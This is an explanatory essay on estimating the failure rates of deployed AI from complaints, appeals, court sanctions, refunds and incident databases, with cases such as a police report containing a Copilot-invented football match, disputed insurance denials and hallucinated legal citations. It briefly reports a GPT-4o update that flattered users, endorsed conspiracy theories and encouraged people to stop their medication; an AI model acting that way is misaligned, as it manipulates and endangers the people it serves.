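# Measuring the failures of deployed AI from complaints, reversals, sanctions, refunds and incident reports

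## What is a downstream signal, and what does it add to a benchmark?

A downstream signal is a recorded event that follows the use of an AI system's output and may indicate a failure, meaning an output or action that was wrong or harmful by some stated standard. Examples include customer complaints, successful appeals, court sanctions, refunds and incident reports. The usual way to measure an AI system's errors is to test it on questions with known answers and count the misses. With downstream signals, evaluators start from what happened after somebody relied on the output and trace it back to the system. Aviation and vaccine safety have kept records of this kind for decades, but the practice is new for AI. In *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026) wrote that they knew of no public mechanism in mainstream use that gathers individual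 reports about one AI system and uses them to evaluate it.

### From an output to a consequence

On 24 October 2025, West Midlands Police gave Birmingham's Safety Advisory Group a report on an upcoming football match between Aston Villa and the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv. The group had decided eight days earlier to bar Maccabi's supporters, and after heavy public criticism it wanted the police evidence in writing. The police wrote that Maccabi had last played in Britain against West Ham United in November 2023, but no such match took place. In a letter titled *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups*, the chief inspector of constabulary traced the false claim to a search with Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant (Cooke, 2026).

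The House of Commons Home Affairs Committee, which oversees policing, questioned the chief constable twice and heard two wrong explanations. The correct one came in a letter of 12 January 2026, eleven weeks after the police report, according to the committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026). Two days later the home secretary said she had lost confidence in him (The Irish Times, *UK home secretary has ‘no confidence’ in police chief*, 2026). In August the police watchdog, the IOPC, announced that it was investigating the conduct of the former chief constable, three officers and a staff member. The staff member is alleged to have taken inaccurate information from AI searches and done nothing to keep it out of briefings.

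It is harder to establish how much harm the output did than to establish that it failed. The OECD's *AI Hallucination in Police Report Leads to Fan Ban and Public Apology* (2026), an entry in the intergovernmental organisation's news-based incident monitor, treats the false report as the cause of the ban. According to Cooke's dates, the invented match cannot have caused the ban, because the ban was already in place when the match was used to defend it. However, the committee found that a police letter of 10 October, written before the decision, also contained claims from an AI search, so Copilot may have contributed to the original advice. By Cooke's account, though, the police did not repeat the letter's inaccuracies when they briefed the meeting that decided on the ban.

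### Three places to measure

A model's developer normally tests it before release on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with known answers. Benchmarks are easy to repeat, and the number of attempts is known exactly. But the main reported score is usually an average over single tries, which can be high even when the model is unreliable. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) presents a test built to show this. It has 544 easy prompts, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them, arranged in 136 families of four close variants. Each of 18 models answered every prompt six times. The five best were right on 96% to 98% of single tries. When the score required four correct answers on each of the four variants, sixteen in all, the same five averaged 85.8%.

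The drop occurs because mistakes compound. If a model makes one mistake in a family's 24 tries, its single-try accuracy is 23/24, or 96%. But for the prompt with the mistake, the chance that four tries drawn from the six are all correct is 5/15, so the family scores 33% on the strict measure. Compounding also widens small differences between models. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 percentage points on single tries and by 29.4 on the strict measure. These figures are not everyday failure rates, because Kelly and colleagues kept only prompts that had already made some model fail. But mistakes still compound in ordinary use, which matters to anyone who needs a system to be right every time.

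A stricter score does not help with situations that the test's designers did not anticipate. Even if 544 prompts were drawn at random from real use, they would have only about a 5% chance of triggering a failure that occurs once in 10,000 uses. A service with a million uses would produce that failure about a hundred times. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026) argues that average scores conceal failures among novice users, minority populations and settings absent from the test. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) adds that users change their behaviour in response to a system, that new uses appear after release, and that people use models incorrectly. Incorrect use is especially hard for a benchmark to detect because the output itself may be fine. For example, a chatbot can correctly state the adult dose of a medicine to a parent who then gives that dose to a child.

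The second place to measure is the live output. The developer, or the deployer that uses the system on customers, patients or citizens, grades what the system produced for real users. The most careful method is a random audit, in which experts review outputs drawn at random. Grading live outputs covers the real mix of requests and can reveal failures that benchmarks miss. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a medical study of more than 300,000 real interactions in which models with strong benchmark scores still gave clinically unsafe or ambiguous responses.

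Such grading can be done on a very large scale. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) analysed about 1.3 million de-identified ChatGPT conversations from four deployments to check forecasts of misbehaviour against what the released models did. The study left out business accounts, coding-tool traffic, temporary chats, outside software that calls the models directly, and users who had not agreed to share their data. Its rates therefore describe only the remaining conversations, which probably leave out much of the use in which an AI output feeds a decision about somebody else.

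A transcript also doesn't show what happens after the user leaves. A grader with a fixture list could have marked Copilot's answer about West Ham as false, but could not have known that it would end up in a police document. That could be learned only at the third place, from the consequences.

Consequences can also expose failures that nobody was testing for. In the third week of April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Users complained online that the model endorsed conspiracy theories and encouraged people to stop taking their medication. OpenAI had not recognised the problem before release, and it withdrew the update about a week later. Dai and colleagues, who recount the episode, warn against taking much comfort from it. This flaw affected nearly everybody and produced funny or alarming screenshots, but one that affected only a small group and was dull to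 post about could have lasted far longer.

### The kinds of signal

Signals differ in who creates the record, what triggers it, and how much of a burden reporting places on the person who reports the failure. That burden deserves the most attention because it affects which failures go unreported.

| Signal | Who creates the record | What triggers it | Cost to the person who raises it |
|---|---|---|---|
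| Complaint | The deployer, from a user's message | A user believes something went wrong | Minutes, and some patience |
| Reversal | A reviewer, tribunal or court | Someone appeals and the reviewer changes the decision | Paperwork, evidence, deadlines, sometimes a fee |
| Sanction | A judge or professional body | A judge or opponent spots misconduct, such as an invented citation | An opponent's working hours; little for a judge who is reading the file anyway |
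| Refund | The company that pays it | A customer asks for money back and the company agrees | Time and proof, with a risk of refusal |
| Incident report | Staff, a company, a journalist or a volunteer | An event appears to meet a definition of harm | Staff time and legal exposure for a company; little for an outsider |

A person who loses five pounds to a chatbot's mistake may not bother to complain, and hardly anyone would take it to a tribunal. Complaints should therefore capture more small failures than appeals do, but also include more mistaken reports. It also matters who holds the record. Dai and colleagues distinguish collection by the organisation that runs the system, by an organisation that uses it, such as a hospital with an AI note-taking tool, and by an outsider such as a regulator or charity. A company knows how many people used its product but has reasons to keep its complaint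 log private. An outsider may be willing to publish its reports but often doesn't know how many times the system was used.

### What a count of reports contains

Let E be the exposure, the number of uses, decisions, miles or people that could have produced a failure. The failure rate p is failures divided by exposure. The reporting probability r is the chance that a failure which occurred ends up in the record. Some people also report a failure where there was none, and f is the chance of such a false report for each use that went well. If each use produces at most one report, the expected number is

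reports = E·p·r + E·(1 − p)·f

If a service is used a million times and 1% of the uses fail, there are 10,000 failures and 990,000 successful uses. If users report 2% of the failures and 0.01% of the successful uses, they file 200 true reports and 99 false ones. Dividing all 299 reports by a million gives a naive failure rate of 0.03%, which is about 33 times too low, and a third of those reports are false.

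Anyone who knew r and f could undo the distortion by solving for p:

p = (reports/E − f) / (r − f)

With the numbers above, this gives 1%. In practice, r is rarely known and cannot be calculated from the count alone. The same 299 reports could come from a failure rate of 0.5% with 4% of failures reported, or a failure rate of 10% with 0.2% reported.

False reports also make an improvement look smaller than it is, and they make up a growing share of complaints as a system gets better. Suppose the developer cuts the failure rate tenfold, to 0.1%. True reports fall from 200 to 20, but false reports stay at about 100 because nearly all uses were already sound. The total falls by only 60%, and five in six reports are now complaints about correct behaviour.

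The reporting probability r also varies between failures. Suppose 500 of the 10,000 failures are serious, and users report 20% of those but only about 1% of the minor ones. The overall reporting probability is still close to 2%, but about half of the true reports concern serious failures, which make up only 5% of all failures. A team that treated the log as a sample of typical failures would greatly overestimate the share that are serious, though this skew may be useful for deciding what to repair first.

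The same difficulty affects public tallies of AI incidents. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) point out that a raw count mixes people's readiness to report (r), the scale of deployment (E) and the frequency of harm per use (p). Their method compares trends in harm and exposure between two periods.

### Six filters before a public record

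For a public incident database, r is small because a failure has to pass every step in a sequence. Mengesha and colleagues list six steps. The pass rates below are invented, and each applies only to failures that passed the previous step.

| Filter | What has to happen | Invented pass rate | Left from 10,000 failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | The harm is noticeable | 50% | 5,000 |
| Attribution | Someone recognises it as an AI failure | 40% | 2,000 |
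| Recording | Someone makes a record, and the record survives | 60% | 1,200 |
| Disclosure | The record reaches a person who reports it | 25% | 300 |
| Capture | The database picks up the report | 50% | 150 |
| Scope | The report fits the database's definition | 80% | 120 |

Although every filter lets through at least a quarter of the failures that reach it, only 1.2% end up in the database. Biases also multiply across the filters. If a second kind of failure is just as common but has half the pass rate at every step, its count is reduced by a further factor of 64, leaving two entries in the database compared with 120 for the first kind. A reader comparing the entries would wrongly conclude that the second kind is rare. Mengesha and colleagues expect, for example, that a shocking chatbot reply that spreads on social media in the United States is more likely to be recorded than a credit-scoring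 model that penalises the residents of certain postcodes in a non-English-speaking country.

The Birmingham case got through all six, but it nearly stopped at attribution. On 1 December 2025 the chief constable blamed the invented match on "social media scraping" and denied that AI was involved. On 6 January he told the Home Affairs Committee that the force did not use AI and that the error came from a Google search. Evidence the committee saw later suggests that the use of Copilot was unauthorised and that nobody had initially told him about it. If an interviewee had not named Copilot to Cooke's inspectors, the episode might well have been recorded as a careless Google search and left out of AI databases as a human error.

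Recording also depended on luck. The false sentence survived because the advisory group had asked for a written report, which someone then leaked to the press. By contrast, the officer who took handwritten notes of a video call with the Dutch police about Maccabi supporters' behaviour in Amsterdam typed them up as an email and disposed of the originals, and Cooke could not establish exactly what the Dutch had said. After the admission, the error was easy to capture in incident databases. The Guardian's *West Midlands police chief apologises after AI error* (2026) is now in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of mostly news articles submitted by contributors, and the OECD's entry is dated 4 March 2026. Few failures have a parliamentary committee pursuing them, and the same invented sentence in a routine licensing file would most likely have stopped at detection.

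Whether a case counts as an incident depends on the definition used. According to Mengesha and colleagues, the AI Incident Database accepts alleged harms and near harms, whereas the OECD limits incidents to events in which AI led to harm and classifies plausible dangers as hazards. If a colleague had deleted the West Ham sentence before the report went out, the AI Incident Database might still have accepted the case as an incident, but under the OECD's definitions it could at most have been a hazard.

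Records made closer to the event pass through fewer filters. A complaint can enter a deployer's log without a journalist reporting it or a database editor accepting it. A tribunal can overturn a wrong decision without anyone at the hearing knowing that software helped to make it, but the reversal then enters the statistics with no link to an AI system.

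## What do appeals and reversals reveal about an error rate?

When somebody appeals a decision, a second reviewer may overturn it. The reversal rate is the share of appealed decisions that are overturned. It leaves out decisions that nobody appealed, which are usually the great majority, yet people often quote it as an error rate. Published figures on American health insurance are detailed enough to show how much difference this makes. The national figures below don't show which decisions involved AI, so they illustrate the method rather than measure any AI system.

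### Bounds from appeals against health insurers

Medicare is the US government's health insurance programme, mainly for people aged 65 and over. By 2024, about 33 million of its members had chosen Medicare Advantage, in which a private insurer provides their benefits under a government contract. For many services, such as hospital stays and chemotherapy, the insurer must agree in advance to pay, a step called prior authorization. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), from the health policy research organisation KFF, reports that insurers denied 4.1 million requests in full or in part. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of those denials, and insurers at least partly overturned 80.7% of the denials that were appealed.

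About 115 of every 1,000 denials led to an appeal. Insurers overturned 93 of them and upheld 22. The other 885 denials were not appealed. If every overturned denial was wrong and every upheld one was right, the share of all denials that were wrong could be anywhere from 9.3%, if all 885 unappealed denials were right, to 97.8%, if all 885 were wrong.

The general formula is short. Let a be the share of denials that people appeal and v the share of appeals that succeed. The error rate among denials then lies between

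a·v and 1 − a·(1 − v)

The distance between the two bounds is 1 − a, which does not depend on the reversal rate, v, so an insurer cannot narrow the range by measuring v more precisely. Narrowing it requires more appeals or another way of examining the decisions that nobody appealed.

People probably don't appeal at random, so the reversal rate of 80.7% may not be a fair estimate of the error rate. A doctor with a strong case has more reason to do the paperwork, which would make appealed denials wrong more often than average and put the true error rate below 80.7%. But some of the patients with the best cases are also the sickest, and may be the least able to appeal. We can't tell from the counts alone which effect is larger.

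The same calculation gives very wide ranges elsewhere in KFF's data:

| Group | Denials appealed | Appeals overturned | Lowest possible error rate | Highest possible error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All Medicare Advantage insurers, 2024 | 11.5% | 80.7% | 9.3% | 97.8% |
| Kaiser Foundation Health Plan, 2024 | 1.6% | 51.0% | 0.8% | 99.2% |
| Traditional Medicare, 2022 | 6.4% | 28.7% | 1.8% | 95.4% |

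Kaiser had the lowest reversal rate of the Medicare Advantage insurers that KFF compared, but it also had the lowest appeal rate, so its range is the widest in the table. Its appeals are therefore not evidence that it makes fewer mistakes than its competitors. It may well do so for other reasons, since it generally runs its own hospitals and asks for prior authorization less often.

### When a reversal does not correct an error

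The bounds assume that a reversal always marks a mistake, but KFF points out that the first request may have lacked the documents needed to justify the service. Suppose a doctor forgets to attach a test result and the insurer denies the request. The doctor appeals with the result attached, and the insurer approves the request. Both decisions were correct based on the file at the time, though the patient waited longer for care.

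If only half the reversals in 2024 corrected a mistake, the lower bound would fall from 9.3% to 4.6%. If none did, it would be zero. The upper bound could be too low, because a reviewer can uphold a wrong decision. If neither reversals nor upheld decisions can be trusted, the error rate could be anywhere from 0% to 100%.

Reversal rates also depend on how the appeal works. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) analysed the prior authorization results for 2025 that insurers published under new federal rules. Among the largest insurers, appeals succeeded 67% of the time in Medicare Advantage, 47% in Medicaid managed care, which serves people on low incomes, and 43% in the federal marketplace for individual insurance. One possible reason for the gap is that Medicare Advantage insurers must send any denial they uphold to an independent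 reviewer. The health department's inspector general has suggested that this gives them a reason to review the first appeal more carefully. Two insurers with equally accurate first decisions could then have quite different reversal rates.

The drop from 80.7% in 2024 to 67% in 2025 is not evidence of improvement, because the later figure covers six large insurers and leaves out urgent requests. KFF also weighted it by enrolment, so Kaiser, which overturned 40% of appealed denials in 2025, counts in proportion to its members rather than its appeals. Nobody can calculate bounds for 2025 from these disclosures, because the rules let insurers publish percentages without saying how many appeals they received. An insurer that reports a reversal rate of 0% does not have to say whether it rejected every appeal or had none.

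### A random audit of denials

Auditors can avoid the problem by choosing the decisions themselves. For *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022), the HHS Office of Inspector General sampled denials issued in the first week of June 2019 by 15 of the largest Medicare Advantage insurers, which together covered nearly 80% of enrollees. The office drew 250 prior authorization denials at random within three groups of insurers, and 247 were eligible.

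Specialists in Medicare's billing and coverage rules read every file. A physician also read those that depended on medical need. If that physician thought the service necessary, or wanted a second opinion, a panel of three physicians discussed the case, and the office accepted that the service was necessary only if the panel agreed. To avoid sending the biggest insurers too many requests for records, the office sampled a smaller share of their files and gave each one more weight. Each sampled denial represented about 104 denials at the two insurers with the most denials and about 21 at the nine smallest.

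From fewer than 250 randomly chosen files, the office estimated that 13.3% of the denials were for requests that met Medicare's coverage rules, with a 95% confidence interval from 8.9% to 19.3%. KFF reports that patients and doctors appealed 7.5% of denials in the same year, 2019, and won more than eight in ten of those appeals. Those figures don't show how many of the unappealed denials were wrong, so the appeals alone put the error rate anywhere from about 6% to over 98%.

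The audit also estimated that 2.8% of denials were for requests that met the rules and that the insurer approved within three months, usually after an appeal. That is about a fifth of the 13.3% of denials that were wrong, so a wrong denial had roughly a one in five chance of showing up as a reversal within three months. In the sample, insurers reversed every appealed denial of a request that met the rules. Most of the wrong denials stood because nobody had challenged them, at least successfully, by the time the office asked for the files.

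The two sources also give a rough idea of how many reversals correct real mistakes. KFF found that appeals overturned at least 6% of all denials in 2019. The inspector general estimated that only 2.8% of denials were later reversed and had rejected requests that met the rules. So perhaps half of all reversals concerned requests that should have been approved the first time, while the others followed new paperwork or a change of mind. The comparison is loose because the confidence interval for the 2.8% reaches 5.7%, KFF's figures cover all insurers for a whole year, and some reversals may have come after the three months were up.

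The two sources also use different standards of error. The inspector general asked whether traditional Medicare would probably have covered the service. An insurer deciding an appeal may also apply its own clinical criteria. One insurer refused a $112 walker to a 76-year-old with post-polio syndrome because its criteria allowed only one such device in five years and the patient had already received a cane in that time. Medicare has no such limit, and the physicians found that the patient could not walk safely with only a cane, so the audit counted the denial among the 13.3%. But the inspector general could not tell whether the agency that runs Medicare would consider every such denial improper, because the agency's guidance on insurers' criteria was too vague. The 13.3% is a failure rate under Medicare's coverage rules, and it would be lower under a standard that accepted the insurers' criteria.

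An audit can also find faults that complaints have not yet exposed. The inspector general's office drew a separate sample of refusals to pay for care that patients had already received, and estimated that 18.1% of such refusals were wrong. In one case, involving $108, the insurer's software had picked the wrong taxpayer number for a physical therapist, who then appeared to be outside the insurer's network. The insurer discovered the fault only when the office asked for the file, and said it might have affected 163 other payment requests. This was an ordinary programming error, but an AI system that repeated a mistake across many small claims could escape notice in the same way.

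### The claim that nH Predict has a 90% error rate

The best-known error rate for an AI system in health insurance comes from a lawsuit. In November 2023 the estates of two Medicare Advantage members, Gene Lokken and Dale Tetzloff, sued UnitedHealth, the largest US health insurer. They alleged in their *Class Action Complaint* (2023) that the company used an AI model called nH Predict to cut off payment for nursing home stays and other care after a hospital visit. The model compares a patient with six million others in a database and estimates how long the patient will need care. The plaintiffs wrote that UnitedHealth knew the model had "a 90% error rate".

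The plaintiffs gave their basis for this figure 37 paragraphs later, where they alleged that "over 90 percent of patient claim denials are reversed" through internal appeals or hearings before a federal judge, and that this proved the model inaccurate. They alleged this "upon information and belief", which means they believed it but did not claim to know it first-hand. The 90% can only be the share of appealed denials that were reversed, even though the sentence literally describes all denials, because the plaintiffs also wrote that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. Wendell Potter, a former insurance executive who now criticises the industry, reads it the same way in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026). He was responding to posts that had presented the 90% error rate as breaking news that September, almost three years after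 the lawsuit began.

The plaintiffs' figures are consistent with almost any error rate. If people appeal 0.2% of denials and win 90% of those appeals, then 0.18% of all denials are proven mistakes and 0.02% were upheld, so the true error rate could be anywhere from 0.18% to 99.98%. The plaintiffs treat the low appeal rate as part of the wrongdoing, because it let UnitedHealth keep the savings from denials that nobody contested. That may be right, but a lower appeal rate also means that appeals provide less evidence about the uncontested denials.

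The plaintiffs took the 0.2% from a KFF study of 2021 claims under marketplace plans, which people buy for themselves under the Affordable Care Act, so it does not describe Medicare Advantage. KFF's prior authorization data for Medicare Advantage show an appeal rate of 7.5% in 2019 and 11.5% in 2024, but those figures cannot replace the 0.2% because they cover every kind of service and are not specific to nH Predict. Joanne Barrows and Susan Hagood used the same 0.2% in a *Class Action Complaint* (2023) against Humana, another insurer that they accuse of using the tool. The *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) against UnitedHealth kept both the 90% and the 0.2%, and added that more than 80% of appealed prior authorization denials are reversed.

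Lokken's case shows why even a complete reversal rate could mislead. He was 91 and recovering from a broken leg and ankle when UnitedHealth stopped paying for his nursing home after about 19 days. He and his family appealed at once, and the company rejected the appeal. If the denial was wrong, as his estate argues, anyone using the reversal rate as an error rate would still count it as correct.

UnitedHealth disputes the link between the model and the denials. When the plaintiffs filed the suit, a spokesperson told Healthcare Dive, a trade publication, that coverage decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the member's plan. In its *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), the company says that nurses and therapists working as care coordinators use nH Predict to plan discharges and help schedule reviews. It says these coordinators can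 approve further care but only physicians can deny it, and that physicians do not rely on nH Predict when they do. The plaintiffs allege that the company set targets to keep nursing home stays within 1% of the model's forecast and disciplined staff who departed from it.

If UnitedHealth is right, a wrong denial is a physician's error, and no count of denials can measure the model's performance. Even if the plaintiffs are right that the forecast in effect decided the case, the accuracy of the forecast is different from the accuracy of the denials. A model could predict the average stay very well and still cause wrong denials for patients who heal slowly.

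The court may never settle how often the denials were wrong. In February 2025 the judge dismissed every claim except two based on the insurance contract, because the others would have required the court to decide matters reserved under federal Medicare law. The remaining claims concern whether UnitedHealth kept its written promise that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. In March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered the company to hand over its documents analysing nH Predict, but not the source code, and to name the staff involved in denials for 300 members of the proposed class. Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case* also reports that the magistrate cited a 2024 Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for this kind of care more than doubled after it began using the tool and the subsidiary behind it.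 That increase is better evidence of an effect than the 90% figure, but it doesn't measure how many of the denials were wrong.

By August 2026, the plaintiffs and UnitedHealth were arguing over whether the company could add a late defence about how insurers set premiums. According to the plaintiffs' *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion for Leave* (2026), the expert reports and the motions to certify a class were still to come.

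### Which disputes reach a decision

Disputes go through a further round of selection before a court judgment, because the parties can settle. George Priest and Benjamin Klein analyzed this selection in *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (1984). Suppose a plaintiff claims $100,000 and a trial would cost each side $20,000. The plaintiff will accept anything above the award they expect minus $20,000, and the defendant will pay anything up to the award they expect plus $20,000. If both sides think the plaintiff has a 90% chance of winning, any settlement between $70,000 and $110,000 leaves both better off than a trial. They go to court only if the plaintiff's estimate of that chance is more than 40 percentage points higher than the defendant's estimate of it.

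Two informed parties will rarely disagree by that much about a clear case. They are much more likely to when the facts are close to the legal dividing line, where a slightly different reading of the evidence turns a probable win into a probable loss. So the clear cases settle, and the cases that go to trial are mostly close. If both sides have the same amount at stake and estimate their chances accurately, the plaintiffs' share of wins at trial approaches 50%, whatever share of the original disputes had merit. Two companies could each lose half their trials over an AI system even if one system failed a hundred times as often as the other.

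The 50% prediction depends on those assumptions. A company that fears a precedent more than a single payment has more at stake than the plaintiff, so it may settle its weak cases and win most of the remaining trials. Steven Shavell showed in *Any Frequency of Plaintiff Victory at Trial Is Possible* (1996) that if one side knows more about the case than the other, the win rate can take any value. This weakens the 50% prediction but makes a win rate even less useful as an error rate.

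An appeal to an insurer involves no such bargaining, so there is no reason to expect a reversal rate near 50%. But each stage of appeal still affects which cases reach the next. The plaintiffs in the Lokken case describe a Medicare Advantage process with five stages, beginning with the insurer and ending with a federal appeals council. If the early stages correct the obvious mistakes, mostly harder cases reach the later ones. A low reversal rate at the last stage could mean that the first decisions were good, or only that an earlier reviewer had already corrected the bad ones.

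### Approvals that nobody appeals

Medicare Advantage insurers also approved 48.7 million requests in full in 2024, and some of those approvals were presumably wrong because the patient did not need the scan or treatment. Neither patients nor doctors have a reason to appeal when a request is approved in full. Even if every appeal reached the right result, the error rate across approvals and denials could be anywhere from 0.7% to 99.8%, based on the appeals data.

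In *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), Himabindu Lakkaraju, Jon Kleinberg and colleagues named the problem that arises when the correct answer, or label, becomes known only for a non-random sample of decisions. In their main example, bail, a court learns whether a defendant would return for trial only if a judge releases them, so the records contain no outcomes for people who stayed in jail. With appeals, a decision gets a label only if someone challenges it, so unappealed denials have none and approvals almost never get one.

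A developer who judges a system by its reversals can make it worse while reversals fall. Suppose an insurer's software handles 10,000 requests. It approves 9,000, all correctly, and denies 1,000, 130 of them wrongly. Patients win 60 appeals. The insurer then loosens the software so that it denies only 200 of the same requests, 20 of them wrongly, and patients win 10 appeals. Reversals have fallen by five-sixths, but the software now approves 690 requests that it used to deny correctly. Patients won't appeal those approvals, so reversals don't reflect them, even though the total number of wrong decisions has risen from 130 to 710.

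The inspector general's audit also misses wrongful approvals, because it sampled only denials. An auditor who wants to measure both kinds of error has to sample approvals at random as well. Statistical methods can sometimes partly correct for the missing cases without a new audit, but they require assumptions about how those cases differ from the recorded ones.

### Error rates for automated content moderation

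Social media platforms make far more automated decisions than insurers do. Article 15 of the EU's Digital Services Act (2022) requires platforms to publish indicators of the accuracy and the "possible rate of error" of their automated moderation, but it doesn't specify a formula. It also requires them to report how many complaints users made about moderation decisions and how often the platforms reversed those decisions, so appeals are an obvious source for the error rate.

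The result depends heavily on what the platform divides by. Suppose its software removes a million posts, the people who wrote them appeal 30,000 of the removals, and staff restore 12,000. Dividing by the number of appeals gives 40%. Dividing by the number of removals gives 1.2%, which the platform could present as 98.8% accuracy. Neither figure is the error rate among all removals. If every appeal was decided correctly, that rate could be anywhere from 1.2%, if all the unappealed removals were right, to 98.2%, if they were all wrong. The nH Predict complaint divided by the number of appeals, which makes the system look worse.

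A removal that nobody appealed may still have been wrong. People who lose a joke or an old comment may not bother to appeal, and nobody will appeal removals from an abandoned account. The 1.2% would also fall if the platform made its complaint form harder to find, even if the software stayed the same. The error rate from a random audit of removed posts would not depend on how easy the form is to find.

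Moderation has one advantage over insurance as a source of labels. Under Article 20 of the Act, a user who reports a post can complain if the platform decides to leave it up, so some wrong approvals do lead to an appeal. But this works only for posts that somebody reports. A threat in a closed group whose members all approve of it will probably not be reported, so the software's failure to remove it will not appear in either figure.

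## What do court sanctions, refunds and insurance claims measure?

People file appeals to get a decision changed. Other records of AI failure exist because somebody wanted a penalty or money. Judges sanction lawyers who cite invented cases, companies refund customers, and insurers pay for crashes. The amount of AI use behind court filings and refunds is usually unknown, but operators of driverless cars log every mile.

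### How a filing enters the Charlotin database

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and researcher, keeps the best-known list of court decisions about material that AI invented. Most involve hallucinated citations, references to cases that don't exist. The list had 2,184 cases on 10 October 2026, 1,492 of them American, according to Vaquill, a company that sells legal data. By late November it had 2,334, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

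Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* includes a decision if the court found or implied that a party relied on hallucinated material. An opponent's allegation is not enough, although he makes exceptions for some decisions in which the court did not confirm that anyone had used AI. An entry doesn't have to involve a sanction, and many record only a warning. Vaquill found that 116 of the 587 American entries involving lawyers in October were marked as professional sanctions.

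A filing gets onto the list only if somebody looks up its citations. Opposing lawyers often do this and judges sometimes do, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). *How GenAI is not yet ready for law* (Cringely, 2026) describes a Justice Department brief with fabricated quotations. The government's opponent, a retired colonel in a dispute about medical benefits, thought the quotations didn't sound like real law and checked them. But in Georgia, a judge sided with a party who had apparently relied on fake cases, and an appeals panel later vacated the order, as Belanger (2025) reported in *It’s “frighteningly likely” many US courts will overlook AI errors, expert says*. The fakes might never have come to light if the losing side had not appealed.

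A judge then has to write about the problem. Some judges may disregard a bad citation, and many disputes settle before a ruling, a form of selection that Priest and Klein analysed. Finally, somebody has to find the decision. Charlotin uses referrals, targeted searches and automated extraction. According to Slashdot's *'AI Slop' in Court Filings*, lawyers who help him use alerts for phrases such as "fabricated cases", so decisions that use different words are easier to miss.

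State trial courts hear the vast majority of American cases, but their opinions rarely reach Westlaw, one of the two main commercial legal databases (The Volokh Conspiracy, *11 Court Opinions in the Last 30 Days Mention AI-Hallucinated Material*, 2025). UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) compares three American lists from early June 2026. Charlotin's list had 1,058 cases, while Lexis, the other main database, had put a warning on 889 decisions and Westlaw on 797. State courts supplied about 32% of Charlotin's cases but only 19% of Westlaw's. The librarian who made the comparison had set up a Westlaw alert for new cases, but it stopped working when Westlaw reworded its warning.

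The list grew from 149 cases in June 2025 to 690 that December, according to eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025). That is about 90 a month. Over the next eleven months it grew by about 150 a month, although the number of cases per quarter fell during 2026. Robert gives 462 cases for the first quarter, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth up to late November. Those figures add up to 1,390, but the list grew by about 1,620 over the same period. If the quarterly figures go by the date of the decision, roughly 230 of the additions were decisions from before 2026 that Charlotin found late. More late finds could make the recent decline look smaller.

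### From a count to a rate

People draw opposite conclusions from the same list. Charlotin told Robert that there aren't that many cases, all things considered. Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, told Bloomberg Government that the problem was "metastasizing". The count can't settle the disagreement because it doesn't measure how often a model hallucinates or what share of filings contain hallucinations.

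A model's hallucination rate is the share of its citations that are false. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, measured it for eight versions of ChatGPT, each of which was once the default for free users. They gave every version the same 92 requests for legal documents, modelled on filings that had got people into trouble, and checked more than 8,000 citations. They counted a citation as hallucinated if the case did not exist or the name belonged to a different case. About 25% of citations from the GPT-3.5 models of 2023 were hallucinated. The rate fell to 1.23% for the best GPT-4o version of mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1 in late 2025.

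In the court record, Vaquill counted 4 American entries involving lawyers for 2023, 14 for 2024 and 207 for 2025. Between 2023 and 2024 the entries more than tripled, while the hallucination rate of the best free model fell by a factor of about 20. More lawyers were probably using AI, and more people were looking for fakes. If a lawyer checks the draft and deletes an invented case, the court never sees the model's failure.

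Calculating a failure rate for AI-assisted filings requires the number of filings that people wrote with AI, which nobody records. *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings*, from Clio, a company that sells software to law firms, compares about 955 documented hallucination cases with roughly 40 million American court cases filed since January 2023, or about one in 42,000. That figure is too low as a failure rate for AI-assisted filings because the 955 cases exclude hallucinations that nobody caught, and the 40 million include cases in which nobody used AI or cited precedent.

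Comparisons between groups have the same problem. Pfefferkorn's *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* covers 114 American cases involving lawyers, and 90% of the law firms in them were solo practices or had at most 25 lawyers. Small firms may be more careless with AI, but they may also file a large share of all documents, use AI more often, or face opponents who check more. ChatGPT appeared in 18 of the 34 cases that named a tool, but this could simply be because more lawyers used it.

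### What a random check of filings would add

Court staff could estimate the share of filings that cite invented cases by drawing filings at random and looking up every citation. If they checked 2,000 filings and found invented cases in 20, the estimated share would be 1%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.6% to 1.5%. They could then estimate the reporting probability by counting how many of those 20 a judge or an opponent had noticed. This estimate would be much rougher. If the count were two, the reporting probability could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 32%, so the staff would need a far larger sample to measure it well.

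The check should also include briefs from before ChatGPT, because otherwise staff might blame AI for mistakes that lawyers were already making without it. Liu and colleagues cite a 2009 court filing that discussed a made-up citation, and their automated checker found more than ten human citation errors in appeal briefs from 2012 to 2021.

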